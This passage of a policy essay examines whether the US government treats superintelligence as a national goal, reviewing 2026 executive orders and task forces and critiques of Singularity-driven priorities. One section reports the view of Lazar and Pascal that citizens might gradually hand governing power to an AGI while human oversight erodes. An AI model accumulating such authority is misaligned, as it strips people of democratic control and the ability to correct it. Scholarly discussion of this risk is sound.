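Five days later Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force. Its official task comes closer to naming superintelligence as an aim than anything in the other texts. Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson* quotes his instruction to coordinate the federal government so "that America continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence". Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, heads the force. The other leaders Trump named are the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's under secretary for research, and the director of the government's personnel office.

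Since the official term still means AI in general, the instruction amounts to staying ahead in AI. The word "continues" fits Trump's belief that America already leads, so the Force's task is to keep that lead, with no set endpoint. Clayton gave a similar reason, the argument about a rival getting there first, when he said that "the risk of not being first is high". STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026) takes the remark from a Wall Street Journal interview.

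The Force reports to Trump and his chief of staff, and has 120 days, until around the beginning of February 2027, to examine the risks and opportunities and recommend what the federal government should do. It will also look at how companies report breaches and hacks involving AI, and at how the government could respond better with its existing powers. Eastern Eye's *Trump’s AI power move* notes that the administration does not present the Force as a conventional regulator.

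The choice of leaders also suggests that the group is meant to report on risks and opportunities rather than rank the government's aims. The four leaders' departments cover spying, consumer protection, weapons research and federal staff. None of the four draws up the budget or runs the Treasury, so the group would have trouble getting a health department to give up money for computing. Trump could add people or powers after he reads the report, which could change this assessment.

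### Prosecutors and testers

The Justice Department set up its own Super Intelligence Task Force under a memorandum dated 13 October and released on 5 November. According to the National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*, the task force will coordinate criminal and civil cases involving AI and recommend enforcement priorities. It will also advise on laws that promote innovation "without burdensome regulation". On request, prosecutors should notify it when they want to open an investigation involving AI, and again before they bring charges.

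Advance notice gives the task force real influence over government decisions, which the renaming order and the Accord lack. If prosecutors wanted to charge a leading AI company with fraud, and the task force told them to drop the case because a conviction would set back the company's work, the government would be putting American leadership ahead of enforcing the law. But the memorandum calls only for notice and coordination, and it lists public safety among the aims of enforcement. Much of it concerns foreign governments and criminals who misuse AI or steal American technology. Only the task force's handling of actual cases could show whether it favours AI companies.

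The government's main testing centre for AI has also adopted the term, changing its name from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. In November 2026 it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to an Associated Press report in Broadband Breakfast's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). Officials there had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some critics feared that this would politicise the centre's findings, while others thought it might bring more money.

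The American centre receives $10 million a year, and its British counterpart roughly $80 million. The 1% of GDP that Jones recommends as a minimum in most of his cases would be about $300 billion a year, or 30,000 times the American centre's budget. The comparison is rough, because companies and other agencies also pay for safety work. But testing is one of the cheapest ways for a state to make the Singularity go better, and a government that put a good Singularity first would be unlikely to economise on it.

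Britain's larger budget does not show that Britain has adopted the goal either, since testing is just as useful to a state that wants to delay superintelligence. The Chinese statements discussed earlier are about leadership in AI and do not show that China has adopted the goal.

### The American documents compared

The table gives the answers for each American case. "Powers" includes the power to direct existing agencies, and the progress column lists what officials could check against the stated aim.

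| Document or programme | Aim | Money or powers | What would count as progress | Does the aim override others? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASA's support for Singularity University, 2009 | Leaders prepared for accelerating change | A site at a NASA research centre | Trained leaders | No |
| January 2025 order and AI Action Plan | Dominance in AI | Review and removal of regulations | A lead over other countries | Over some regulation |
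| Genesis Mission, November 2025 | Faster scientific discovery | Direction of the Energy Department's laboratories and computers | Faster discovery | No: it serves other national aims |
| Order 14409, June 2026 | Innovation and security in AI | Instructions to agencies on security | Better-protected federal systems | Over mandatory licensing |
| Order 14434, September 2026 | A new official name for AI | Rules on agencies' wording | Agencies using the name | No |
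| White House Accord, September 2026 | Confidence in the safety of advanced AI | None: companies make voluntary promises | Safeguards that pass an audit | No |
| Super Intelligence Force, October 2026 | Continued American leadership in AI | Coordination of agencies | A report in 120 days and a continued lead | Not so far |
| Justice Department task force, October 2026 | Protection of American leadership and public safety | Coordination of prosecutions, with advance notice on request | Coordinated enforcement | Possible, but not stated |

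None of the eight meets the full definition of a guiding goal. The Genesis Mission has the most substance, because automating research could hasten the Singularity by accident, but its stated aim is ordinary scientific progress. The September order has the most suitable title but the least effect. The refusal to license models is the clearest case of a government choosing one aim over another, but the aim it chose was AI innovation in general.

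If officials learned that no Singularity could happen this century, they would have little reason to rewrite any of these texts. The Energy Department would still want faster research, prosecutors would still pursue people who steal American technology, and the companies would still need to stop their systems from hacking other people's computers. The name "Super Intelligence" would seem more exaggerated, but its legal definition would fit just as well.

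A government can have a guiding goal that it never writes down. If that goal were the Singularity, one would expect to find some large sacrifice that only the Singularity could justify, such as a deep cut to a popular programme to pay for research on superintelligence. These documents contain no example of this. Trump has removed rules, refused licences, put the intelligence chief in charge of coordination and told the country that whoever wins AI wins. Together, these choices suggest a consistent preference for speed within AI policy, but the goal they point to is American leadership. Even leadership does not always come first, as Trump showed when he allowed Nvidia to sell advanced chips to China.

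Executive orders are also a weak basis for such a goal because the next president can revoke them. Trump scrapped the Biden administration's AI policies immediately after returning to office, according to the 2026 White House fact sheet. If the Singularity arrives in 2045, as Kurzweil expects, a goal that Trump adopted now would have to last through five presidential elections. A statute would last longer, as would a fund that Congress could not easily divert money from, but Congress has enacted neither for this purpose.

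Some members of Congress have named superintelligence in a bill and defined it in close to the technical sense. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act of 2026, introduced in both chambers in September, would ban AI that surpasses human cognitive abilities across most fields or could destroy or disempower humanity. It would create a department to enforce the ban and set prison sentences of up to 20 years for some reckless breaches. It would also pause development of systems trained with at least 10^25 computing operations until the department had staff and safety rules in place. The bill has the definition, powers and numerical threshold that the White House texts lack, but its purpose is to prevent superintelligence. Neither chamber's version has become law.

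## Whether the goal crowds out present problems and democratic choice

No government has yet given up a popular programme to pursue the Singularity. Critics who say the goal distorts public priorities are therefore predicting what would happen if a government adopted it, or objecting to the attention superintelligence already receives. Some think the stakes are so large that no other aim could compete. Others think people too easily turn a possibility into a duty to act, or that officials would come to treat the Singularity as settled and fit their other policies around it.

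### When large numbers outweigh everything else

Suppose a health ministry can pay for either a vaccine that will certainly save 100,000 lives or a research project with a one-in-a-million chance of saving 10^15. Multiplying the chance by the number of lives, the project would save a billion lives on average, 10,000 times as many as the vaccine. An official who wants to save as many lives as possible on average should choose the project unless its chance of success is below one in ten billion.

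About 8.2 billion people are alive, so nearly all of the 10^15 would be people who do not exist yet. By the lower of Bostrom's estimates in "Astronomical Waste", a delay of less than two minutes loses 10^15 potential lives.

The usual reason to go by expected value is that gains and losses average out over many decisions. A state that funds a thousand road-safety schemes, each with an even chance of saving ten people, can count on saving about 5,000. The gains and losses from the research project would not average out over any period a government could plan for. If the ministry faced the same choice every year for 10,000 years, always choosing the vaccines would save a billion people, while always choosing the research project would carry a 99% chance of saving nobody.

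The ministry could not know the odds well enough to choose between the project and the vaccine. No evidence is likely to distinguish a one-in-a-million chance of success from one in a hundred billion, yet the vaccine is the better choice if the chance is one in a hundred billion. The project might also do harm. If it had a one-in-a-million chance of success and a 1.1-in-a-million chance of preventing the same 10^15 lives, the average result would be a net loss of 100 million lives. Whether 100,000 real patients were treated would then depend on a difference of one in ten million between the two probabilities. Anyone who wanted the ministry's money could also win the argument by claiming that even more lives were at stake, a problem philosophers call Pascal's mugging.

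Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025), in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper for the advocacy organisation AlgorithmWatch, object that this method favours whatever is easy to quantify. An official can put a number on extinction but not on dignity or justice, so the calculation leaves out rights. They suspect that it also neglects dangers that arise indirectly. For example, human rights violations might weaken democracy, and a weakened democracy might fail to cooperate against a later threat to civilisation. They concede that showing how common this bias is would take more research. They also distrust the probabilities, because the estimated chance of human-level AI by 2030 comes from expert opinion rather than from repeated trials, as it would for a coin toss.

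The philosopher Huw Price (2024) defends part of the reasoning in *Big bang, low bar*. He argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the more unlikely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. He points out that nobody had large trials to go by before the Space Shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986. NASA managers said they aimed for a one-in-100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while its engineers put the risk nearer one in 100. Managers overruled engineers who had correctly warned that the rubber seals might fail in freezing weather.

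Those engineers were asking for a delayed launch, a small sacrifice when seven lives were at risk. Price's low bar suits precautions of that kind, such as testing a system or listening to the people who built it, but not one as disruptive as reorganising a state. His principle is also about avoiding disasters, so it gives little support for rushing. He suggests the accident rate of commercial flights, about one in 10 million, as a very crude limit on the acceptable risk from AI that threatens the whole species. This is 30 times stricter than Compton's limit for the first atomic test, and a government that adopted it could not launch a superintelligence on anything like present evidence.

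Price accepts that Pascal's mugging is a reasonable worry in general, but thinks it is irrelevant to AI because the claimed chances of disaster are far from tiny. The median answers of 5% and 10% in the survey of AI specialists support him. A 5% risk of killing everyone amounts to 410 million deaths on average, excluding future generations. But the worry still applies when the ministry chooses a programme, because any one programme may have only a tiny effect on a large risk. A project that cut the risk by a thousandth of a percentage point would save 82,000 people on average, nearly as many as the vaccine, but nobody could confirm that it had worked.

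Governments already use expected values when they have enough evidence to distinguish one probability from another, for example when they value a life at $10 million to judge a safety rule. Without such evidence, a government would do better to set aside a fixed share of its budget for unlikely catastrophes and spend it as well as it can. It would spend too little if preventing those catastrophes really were worth as much as forecast, but nobody could increase the share just by forecasting larger stakes.

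### From "if" to "then"

In *If and Then* (2007), the philosopher Alfred Nordmann criticises arguments that move from a possible technology to a consequence that needs attention now. By the end of such an argument, the speaker has started to treat the possibility as a fact.

Nordmann's clearest example is ageing. If people could ever conquer ageing, they would have to ask whether withholding the treatment amounted to murder. Nordmann accepts that question, but he objects when it is reduced to the claim that anyone who doubts the research is complicit in murder, because everyone would then have a duty to support the work, however unlikely it was to succeed.

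Someone who used Bostrom's results to argue against delay, but left out his assumptions, would be making the mistake Nordmann describes. A politician could easily blame hesitation for a year's 62 million deaths, however unlikely the research was to prevent them. If a research programme has a one-in-ten chance of leading to a cure for ageing and every other cause of death, delaying it by a year leads to 6.2 million deaths on average. If the chance is one in a thousand, the average is 62,000.

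Extrapolating from a graph can also obscure the fact that a prediction is conditional. Nordmann quotes the minutes of a workshop on devices that let paralysed people spell words on a screen by concentrating. In 2002 these devices handled 2 bits a minute, and four years later they handled 40, or about five letters. According to the minutes, similar progress might make them as fast as natural speech by 2020. Nordmann replied that learning to steer a device by effort was not an early stage of transmitting thoughts, so the faster spelling did not show a trend towards it. His objection means that the trend is no reason to expect communication at the speed of speech, though it does not rule out achieving that by some other route.

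A year later, Nordmann (2008) made the same complaint about the Singularity itself in *Singular Simplicity*. He describes the Singularity as exponential growth carried to its logical conclusion, an idea so bold that people forget to doubt it.

Nordmann contrasts this with the response to global warming. Politicians and the public first asked whether the warming was real, then looked for ways to slow or stop it, and nobody proposed an ethics for life under water. He wants people to ask about any predicted technology what current research can do and why anyone should want it to go further.

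For AI, the result of this test has changed since 2007. Nordmann criticised Bostrom for writing that people should consider the possibility of intelligent machines within 50 years because nobody could show that they were impossible. Bostrom had little other support for the claim at the time. Economists can now estimate how much AI speeds up the engineers who build it, so the evidence for Good's loop comes partly from present conditions, as Nordmann asks. Present conditions provide no similar evidence for 1,400-year lives or the merging of minds with machines. A ministry that followed Nordmann's method would take Good's version of the Singularity seriously and treat most of Kurzweil's as speculation.

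Nordmann also calls ethical concern a scarce resource that people should not waste on incredible futures. Committees do have limited time, but they cannot allocate it by likelihood alone. An unlikely catastrophe may deserve more attention than a certain nuisance, and debating a technology before it exists can still change what researchers build. Price and Nordmann appear to disagree about the burden of proof, but a government could follow both by requiring little evidence to study a danger and much more to reorganize its budget around a hoped-for benefit.

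### Planning around a future that may not come

Loi and colleagues fear that AGI has become an assumption that constrains every other policy, when it should be one outcome among others that a government may promote or avoid. Their main example is the environment. Hassabis said in 2025 that AI's help with the climate would far outweigh the energy it uses, and others expect AI to make fusion power commercially viable. Loi and colleagues ask what happens if fusion comes too late, or solves the energy problem but not the demand for water.

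The danger grows when several ministries plan this way. Suppose an energy ministry delays wind farms because AI will deliver fusion, a finance ministry delays pension reform because growth will cover the cost, and a health ministry trains fewer doctors because machines will diagnose patients. If each plan had an independent 50% chance of failing, the chance that all three failed would be 12.5%, but it rises to 50% if they all depend on the Singularity arriving on time.

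Loi and colleagues present the philosophers William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse as examples of this attitude. The two wrote that it makes sense "in many cases" to plan to make superintelligence safe and then rely on it to solve other problems. But they added that some challenges will arise before superintelligence can help, and that work on some solutions has to start well in advance. The criticism is therefore a little unfair to them. It fits Altman better, since he has said that OpenAI is confident it knows how to build AGI.

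Suppose a disease kills 100,000 people a year, a public health programme would halve the deaths, and a Singularity will bring a cure in 20 years. The programme would save a million people over those 20 years. A Singularitarian could reply that bringing a successful Singularity forward by six days would save as many, and the arithmetic is right, since 170,000 people die each day worldwide. But the health ministry knows how to run its programme, while nobody knows how to bring the Singularity forward by six days or how to check afterwards that it had come sooner.

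### Religion and escapism

John Horgan, a science journalist, wrote in 2008 that scientists and engineers should help solve problems such as poverty, climate change and AIDS instead of indulging in "escapist, pseudoscientific fantasies like the singularity". He called the singularity a religious vision, and IEET's *Is The Singularity A Religious Doctrine?* quotes his phrase "a kind of rapture for nerds", which refers to the Christian belief that Jesus will carry the faithful up to heaven and leave everyone else behind.

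Horgan's case was partly scientific. Nobody has worked out the neural code, the rules by which brain activity becomes thought. Each person's mind may also be irreducible, which would make it extremely hard to copy someone into a computer. This is an objection to one of the hopes people attach to Kurzweil's version, but not to Good's machine, which would not have to copy anybody.

Horgan repeated the charge in Scientific American's *Singularity Schtick*, where he called the movement a cult. More recently, in *The Singularity Cult*, he complained that the movement sees life as a battle and winning as its purpose. That description fits the race between countries better than it fits the first Singularitarians, whose principle of Globalism ruled out that attitude.

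According to *Ray Kurzweil: The Singularity is Not a Religion* (2008), a journalist at a conference asked Kurzweil whether the Singularity had become a religious movement within science. He replied that the idea came from more than 30 years of research on technology trends, though he admitted that some of it looks like a way of transcending human limits. He gave Science Cheerleaders a similar answer when a reader asked about "the geek Rapture", denying that he had started from the religious idea and worked backwards.

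Horgan was also asking what engineers should work on, and whether the idea came from honest research or religion doesn't determine whether it is a good use of their time. A reporter for The New Atlantis who heard Kurzweil reply to critics in 2009 thought he was answering common misconceptions and avoiding his ablest opponents. In 2008 the movement was too small to draw many scientists away from medicine or climate research, so the charge of escapism was mostly about attitude. A government that adopted the goal could move a great many scientists out of those fields.

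The critic Dale Carrico also sees religion in the Singularity, but his objection is political. *A Superlative Schema* (Carrico, 2007) matches each of three technological promises with a traditional attribute of God, and then with the ordinary public work needed to give that promise any practical meaning.

| Attribute of God | Technological promise | Public work behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing everything | Superintelligence | Science and other tested knowledge |
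| Being able to do anything | Greatly enhanced powers, especially very long life | Health care that people consent to, and public health policy |
| Perfect goodness | Superabundance | Public investment and private enterprise that serve the general welfare |

Carrico argues that promises such as superabundance depend on this shared work but take it out of politics. Even if a machine made food almost free, people would still have to settle who owns the machine and who gets the food, by voting, bargaining or fighting. Someone who expects the machine to settle these questions has lost interest in the part citizens can influence.

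An anonymous reader of his blog raised the good objection that people cannot ignore the future, because today's choices depend on what they expect of it. If today's five-year-olds have a substantial chance of living for 1,000 years and today's 50-year-olds have none, that is a reason to spend more on saving the children. If a five-year-old has 75 years left and a 50-year-old has 30, saving the child gains 2.5 times as many years of life. If the child has a 10% chance of living another 1,000 years instead of 75, the ratio rises to about 5.6. A health ministry that accepted this reasoning would move money from heart disease to paediatrics because of a treatment that nobody has invented.

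Carrico replied that he does not oppose foresight, but wants people to consider many possible futures, start from what is emerging now, and respect the variety of people with a stake in the result. That is sensible, but it leaves open what the ministry should do about the 10%. The ministry would probably have to ignore that figure until somebody could show that it was not closer to zero.

### The ideologies behind AGI

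The philosopher Émile Torres and the AI ethicist Timnit Gebru trace the pursuit of AGI to a group of beliefs they call TESCREAL: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Longtermism, which matters most for public priorities, holds that effects on the distant future are among the most important considerations in ethics. Torres thinks this leads people to neglect or harm those alive today for the sake of trillions who might live later, and suggests that people who believe they are creating paradise could justify any means.

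In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, an essay for the magazine Asterisk, Brennan accepts that many people in Silicon Valley share assumptions that outsiders do not. Yudkowsky wants to pause AI research indefinitely, and the investor Marc Andreessen thinks that people who push for delay are responsible for deaths, but both expect AI to shape the whole future. Brennan objects that Torres treats everyone who holds one of the seven TESCREAL beliefs as if they held them all. An effective altruist who worries about AI may not want to live forever or settle other galaxies.

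Brennan also denies that these groups act on their strangest thought experiments. Philosophers have long debated disturbing cases without living by them, and longtermists generally regard Pascal's mugging as a paradox that needs a solution. People who worry about AI mostly expect it soon, so they are not devoting their lives to a one-in-a-billion chance. It also isn't odd to care about people who don't exist yet. Anyone who accepts higher petrol prices now to keep an island above water in a century already cares about them.

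Much of the disagreement is about facts. Brennan cites the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that climate change has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing human extinction. A longtermist who believed that AI posed no risk of extinction would treat climate change as far more urgent than most governments do.

Brennan points out that large funders in the movement spread their grants between present and future people. It makes sense to take the easy opportunities in many areas and leave the hard ones, even in the area with the most to gain. This is a good defence of the funders, but a government that divided its effort in the same way would have given up premise 4. Torres's question about what is off limits is also more pressing for a state, which can tax and imprison people, than for the movement Brennan is defending, which lobbies and gives money away.

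### Testing the claim of distraction

Researchers can test whether talk of extinction makes people care less about the harm AI does now. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online survey experiments run between February and June 2024, with 10,800 participants in all. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third had 4,800 Americans.

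In each experiment, one group read five news headlines and opening passages about AI as a threat to humanity. A second group read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The headlines were real, but ChatGPT had rewritten them in the style of the New York Times so that the style would be the same across groups. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how much they would matter.

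As intended, the headlines about extinction raised ratings of AI's capacity to cause existential harm, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They did not reliably lower concern about immediate harms, as the table shows.

| Rating of immediate harms | Effect of the extinction headlines |
|---|---|
| AI's capacity to cause them (five-point scale) | Up 0.18 in the first experiment; up 0.12 in the third, but not reliably |
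| Their likelihood (ten-point scale) | Up 0.36 in the second, but not reliably; no clear effect in the third |
| Their impact (ten-point scale) | Down 0.42 in the second, on the borderline; no clear effect in the third |

Only the fall of 0.42 looks like distraction. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with that many tests, three or four would pass the usual significance threshold by chance even if none were true. After they corrected for this, the fall narrowly missed the threshold, and it did not reappear in the larger third experiment. Participants in every group of that experiment thought AI was more able and more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

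*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on LessWrong, goes too far in concluding that the claim of distraction "simply is not true". Hoes and Gilardi measured opinions just after people had read a few short passages, and years of coverage might have a different effect. Their main results also come from ratings, which allow a participant to rate every danger highly. A legislative committee with 30 days of hearings has to choose, because it cannot use the same day for both superintelligence and deepfakes. The study also cannot show how ministers divide a budget. Finally, it tested the effect of warnings, whereas a government that pursued the Singularity would mostly promise benefits.

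Evidence about budgets and politicians' time is weaker. Loi and colleagues report that the foundation Open Philanthropy has directed $336 million to AI safety research, and that its fellowship scheme placed an adviser in 2022 with Senator Martin Heinrich, who later became one of four senators leading the Senate's work on AI policy. This shows that people worried about the long term have money and access. Showing that they also draw attention away from present problems would require knowing what the donors and the senator would have done otherwise. The $336 million might have gone to malaria nets or pandemic research, and none of it to the victims of biased software.

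### Whether democracies should allow the pursuit of AGI

Most debate about AI policy is about guardrails that limit harm while companies keep developing AI. Lazar and Pascal (2024), in *AGI and Democracy*, think people have overlooked the earlier question of whether a democracy should allow anyone to pursue AGI at all. AGI would change everybody's life, yet a few people at a few companies are deciding to build it, which Lazar and Pascal call "self-evidently undemocratic". They also don't accept that AGI is inevitable, because countries have managed to hold back human cloning.

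Lazar and Pascal are right that no electorate has been asked about the Singularity, although companies have introduced other transformative technologies without a vote, and a legislature that leaves something legal has in a sense allowed it. A national goal would improve on the present arrangement in this respect, since a party could put it in a manifesto and voters could reject it.

Lazar and Pascal also ask who would control the work if voters approved it. Some companies invite the public to comment on how their systems should behave, but the companies still decide which questions to ask. Investors' interests will conflict with the public's over matters such as which data to train on, and with tens of billions of dollars at stake, the investors will usually prevail. Lazar and Pascal would therefore add a public developer, driven only by the public interest, alongside the private ones. They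 think the American plan for a National AI Research Resource is a step in that direction, but would need about ten times the commitment.

Their deepest worry is that citizens would gradually hand power to an AGI even if it stayed perfectly safe and obedient. An AGI that is better than most people at nearly all mental tasks will probably be better at governing too. Officials would first give it rules to enforce, then let it choose which problems to tackle, and finally let it set the country's priorities. Each step would be convenient, and nobody would have to seize power.

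Democracies already delegate decisions to central banks and judges. This is tolerable because citizens understand roughly what these bodies do and can change their powers. Bullock (2025), in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, hopes to preserve something similar with technical safeguards, adaptive rules, and institutions that combine people and machines under meaningful human oversight. Lazar and Pascal doubt that such oversight would last. They conclude from decades of experience with automation that people who only watch a machine fail to step in when it matters. If they are right, officials required by law to sign every decision would soon approve everything. Lazar and Pascal also don't think that having some AGIs control others is an adequate answer.

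Lazar's more recent *Navigating the AGI Reckoning* leaves more room for hope. It describes liberal democratic institutions as already sliding into crises that reinforce one another. Lazar thinks AI might lead to authoritarian rule across the world, or might be the best hope of escaping those crises. Such different outcomes seem to strengthen the case for letting voters choose, but voters would have very little idea what they were choosing.

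### Voting for an outcome nobody can describe

A government that pursued the Singularity in Vinge's sense, an event whose outcome cannot be predicted, could not tell voters what they would get. A party that promises a railway can publish the route, and an auditor can later check how much track the builders laid and what it cost. A ministry for the Singularity could report how many chips it had bought, but it could not show that the country was closer to anything voters wanted. It could also describe almost any setback as progress.

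Narrowing the goal solves part of the problem of democratic consent. Building I. J. Good's ultraintelligent machine, for example, is a definite enough goal for a parliament to vote on. People also consent to things whose results they can't foresee, such as adopting a constitution, going to war or having children. They can agree to a procedure, so a parliament could approve research up to a certain test, hear the results, and vote again before anyone went further.

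The last of those votes would differ from the others because the next government might have no way to undo a superintelligence. Elections protect people from bad decisions by letting a new government reverse them. Many countries require a supermajority, or two votes with an election in between, to amend their constitutions, and it would be strange to require less for superintelligence. Such a rule would slow the decision, and a government that thought a rival was close behind would be tempted to skip it.

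The polls already mentioned suggest that voters would reject a policy of haste. The 64% of Americans who want proof of safety first oppose rushing to superintelligence, but they do not oppose ever building it. The figure also does not show that extinction is their main fear, since Hoes and Gilardi's participants thought immediate harms more likely. The 71% who want stricter limits on AI in general may be worried about their jobs or electricity bills.

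Neither question covered what people would give up. To measure support for a guiding goal, pollsters would have to ask whether people would accept longer hospital queues or smaller pensions to bring superintelligence closer. They would also have to word the question carefully, because since Trump's renaming order, some people who say they favour "Super Intelligence" might be thinking of a chatbot.

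## Whether the goal misdirects public money and industrial policy

People can't say what they would give up for superintelligence unless they know what it would cost. The relevant cost is the opportunity cost, the value of the best alternative use of the same money, people or attention. A programme that took 0.4% of American GDP each year, the share that went to the Manhattan Project, would now cost about $120 billion a year. Its opportunity cost would be very high if Congress would otherwise have spent the money on vaccines, but if the money would have gone to unneeded airports, the country would lose little even if the programme failed.

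### What companies pay and what the public pays

Companies pay for much of the work on superintelligence. *Ex-Google CEO says superintelligence is tech's holy grail* (Smith, 2025) reports that some of Silicon Valley's biggest companies are investing billions of dollars in this work. A government could not redirect that money to hospitals by abandoning the Singularity as a goal, so critics should not count the full price of a private data centre as a public loss.

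The public pays through grants, tax relief, loans and electricity bills, and it loses the research that the government stops funding. The table shows what $100 million of support might cost the public under each of four forms. The terms are invented but not unusual.

| Support | Terms | Cost to the public |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million grant | The company keeps the money | $100 million |
| $100 million of power lines | A data centre agrees to repay the cost over 40 years but closes after 10, and other customers pay the rest | $75 million, before interest |
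| $100 million loan | The company pays 4% for ten years, when private lenders would charge 7% | $21 million |
| Tax relief on $100 million of chips | The company deducts the price from its profits immediately instead of over five years, and pays tax at 21% | $1.6 million |

A minister could announce any of these as $100 million of support for AI, so voters would learn very little from the announcement. The tax relief costs little because it mostly postpones the company's tax. The loan would cost far more than $21 million if the borrower went bankrupt.

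Public money also gains the public nothing if the company would have gone ahead without it. This is most likely where private investors are already eager to invest, as they are in the largest AI systems.

Some costs of AI, such as higher electricity bills for other customers, never appear in an AI budget. Eric Schmidt, Google's chief executive from 2001 to 2011, called electricity the "natural limit" on superintelligence, as Smith reports. A country cannot build many power stations in a year, so a new data centre takes some of its power from other customers by pushing up the price. If prices rise by 10%, a public hospital with a $2 million electricity bill pays another $200,000. In March 2026, Schmidt published a commentary in Fortune titled "Big Tech should power its own AI ambitions". If companies did so, households would no longer have to pay for unused power lines, but the companies would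 still compete with everybody else for turbines and electricians.

Skilled people are scarce in the same way. Suppose a ministry raises its spending on AI researchers by 20%, but universities can find only 5% more. Pay then rises by about 14%, and most of the new money goes to people who were already doing the work. Medical laboratories that hire from the same pool must match the higher pay or lose staff. A government can ease the shortage by training more researchers, which takes years, or by admitting them from abroad.

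### Inventing a technology and using it

Even successful research may be the wrong thing for a state to fund. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues that countries rise by spreading general-purpose technologies (those with many uses, such as electricity) through their economies faster than their rivals do. In his view, which country invented the technology matters much less.

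According to a New Yorker summary of Ding's evidence, quoted on Princeton University Press's page for his book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, steel, electricity, chemicals and automobiles helped make the United States the world's leading economy, but American firms pioneered fewer than a third of the relevant innovations. This shows that a country can lead while taking most of its important technologies from elsewhere. Invention may still have mattered, because a little under a third could be more than any other country's share. Four industries in one country are also a small sample.

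In an interview with The Wire China, Ding argues that political leaders are fixating on the wrong things in the AI race, and that the United States is better than China at spreading key technologies. Abraham and colleagues present evidence that China may care more about adoption than about the most advanced models. This is compatible with Ding's view, because China could prioritize adoption and still be worse at it than the United States. If Ding is right, an American government that puts everything into getting to superintelligence first is neglecting the spread of AI, where it has an advantage over China.

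To illustrate the objection, suppose a government can pay for only one of two programmes. The first develops a very advanced AI system that raises productivity by 10% in 20% of the economy, which adds 2% to output. The second helps ordinary firms use existing AI and raises productivity by only 5%, but in 60% of the economy, which adds 3%.

The comparison changes if the advanced system later spreads. If it reaches the same 60% of the economy after 15 years, it then adds 6% to output instead of 2%. The country that chose it is behind by one percentage point of output a year for 15 years and ahead by three points a year after that, so its cumulative output catches up in year 20. But this assumes the other country never gets the advanced system. If that country can buy the system from abroad in year 15, and its firms are already used to working with AI, it may never fall behind.

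### How far AI has spread

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to take time to spread, as earlier technologies did. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides for the World Bank, Narayanan distinguishes between inventing a method, building products with it, early adoption and later adaptation. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, are an invention, and a code editor that uses one is a product. Early adoption begins when individuals use AI to create simple apps, and Narayanan gives extreme personalisation as an example of adaptation.

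Narayanan sees a "big gap between models and products" and warns that testing a model does not show whether a product based on it is useful. A ministry that tracked its progress towards the Singularity by models' test scores would be measuring only improvements in the models themselves.

A factory owner would get more from a robot that could find the right shelf than from one that could do a back flip. Robots have made real progress in balance and can do back flips. But a news report quoted by the blog New Savanna (2025) describes a robot sports event at which a sprinting robot knocked down a member of staff, and an expert in the report says the type used there usually needs a human operator to guide it.

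Surveys of AI use can overstate how far it has spread. In the survey mentioned earlier, about 40% of American workers used generative AI at work. If they used it for a tenth of their tasks, it would be involved in only 4% of the country's work, far below the 60% in the example. Counting firms has the same weakness, because a firm where one accountant drafts letters with a chatbot counts as much as one that has reorganised its warehouses around AI. To find out how much room is left for adoption, a government would have to ask about tasks and hours.

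In August 2025, New Savanna quoted from an essay by Eric Schmidt and Selina Xu called "Silicon Valley Needs to Stop Obsessing Over Superhuman A.I." Schmidt and Xu begin by saying that nobody can be sure how soon AGI will arrive. Schmidt does not oppose advanced AI, and he helped write "Superintelligence Strategy." "Superintelligence Strategy" argues that the United States should compete with China but should not sprint.

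Uncertainty about when AGI will arrive favours spending on existing tools, which are useful whether it arrives or not, but advanced research can still be the better choice if its potential benefit is large enough. Suppose $1 billion spent on helping firms use today's AI brings $1.5 billion in benefits, while the same sum spent on advanced research brings $10 billion if AGI arrives within ten years and $0.5 billion if it doesn't. The research is the better choice if the chance of AGI within ten years is above about 11%, and many people would accept that it is. But this comparison holds only if the $10 billion is the extra benefit from the government's own $1 billion. If companies would have built AGI at the same time without that money, the extra benefit may be close to zero, however valuable AGI turns out to be.

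### AGI as the single goal of research

A goal can also affect which research people do and how well they do it. In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) argue against making AGI the single goal of the whole field. They argue that talk of AGI worsens six "traps", habits that make it harder to choose good goals.

1. *Illusion of consensus.* People use the same word and wrongly assume that they want the same thing.
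2. *Supercharging bad science.* Vague goals lead to claims that nobody can refute. Researchers may run an open-ended experiment and then present whatever they found as the test of a theory.
3. *Presuming value-neutrality.* Researchers treat a choice as purely technical when it also depends on political or ethical views, such as which abilities count as intelligence.
4. *Goal lottery.* A goal wins because of luck or incentives rather than merit. Researchers chase top scores on popular tests, for instance, because high scores bring money and reputation.
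5. *Generality debt.* Developers rely on a system's flexibility to put off deciding what it is for. Engineers then find it hard to test, because a system that is supposed to work everywhere has no normal operating conditions.
6. *Normalized exclusion.* A few people set the goals, without those whom the systems affect, experts from other fields, or researchers who cannot afford the computing power.

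A ministry could fall into most of these traps as easily as a laboratory could. Generality debt is the most expensive for a treasury, because a department that expects one general system to serve schools, courts and hospitals can put off asking what each of them needs, and may buy the computers before it asks.

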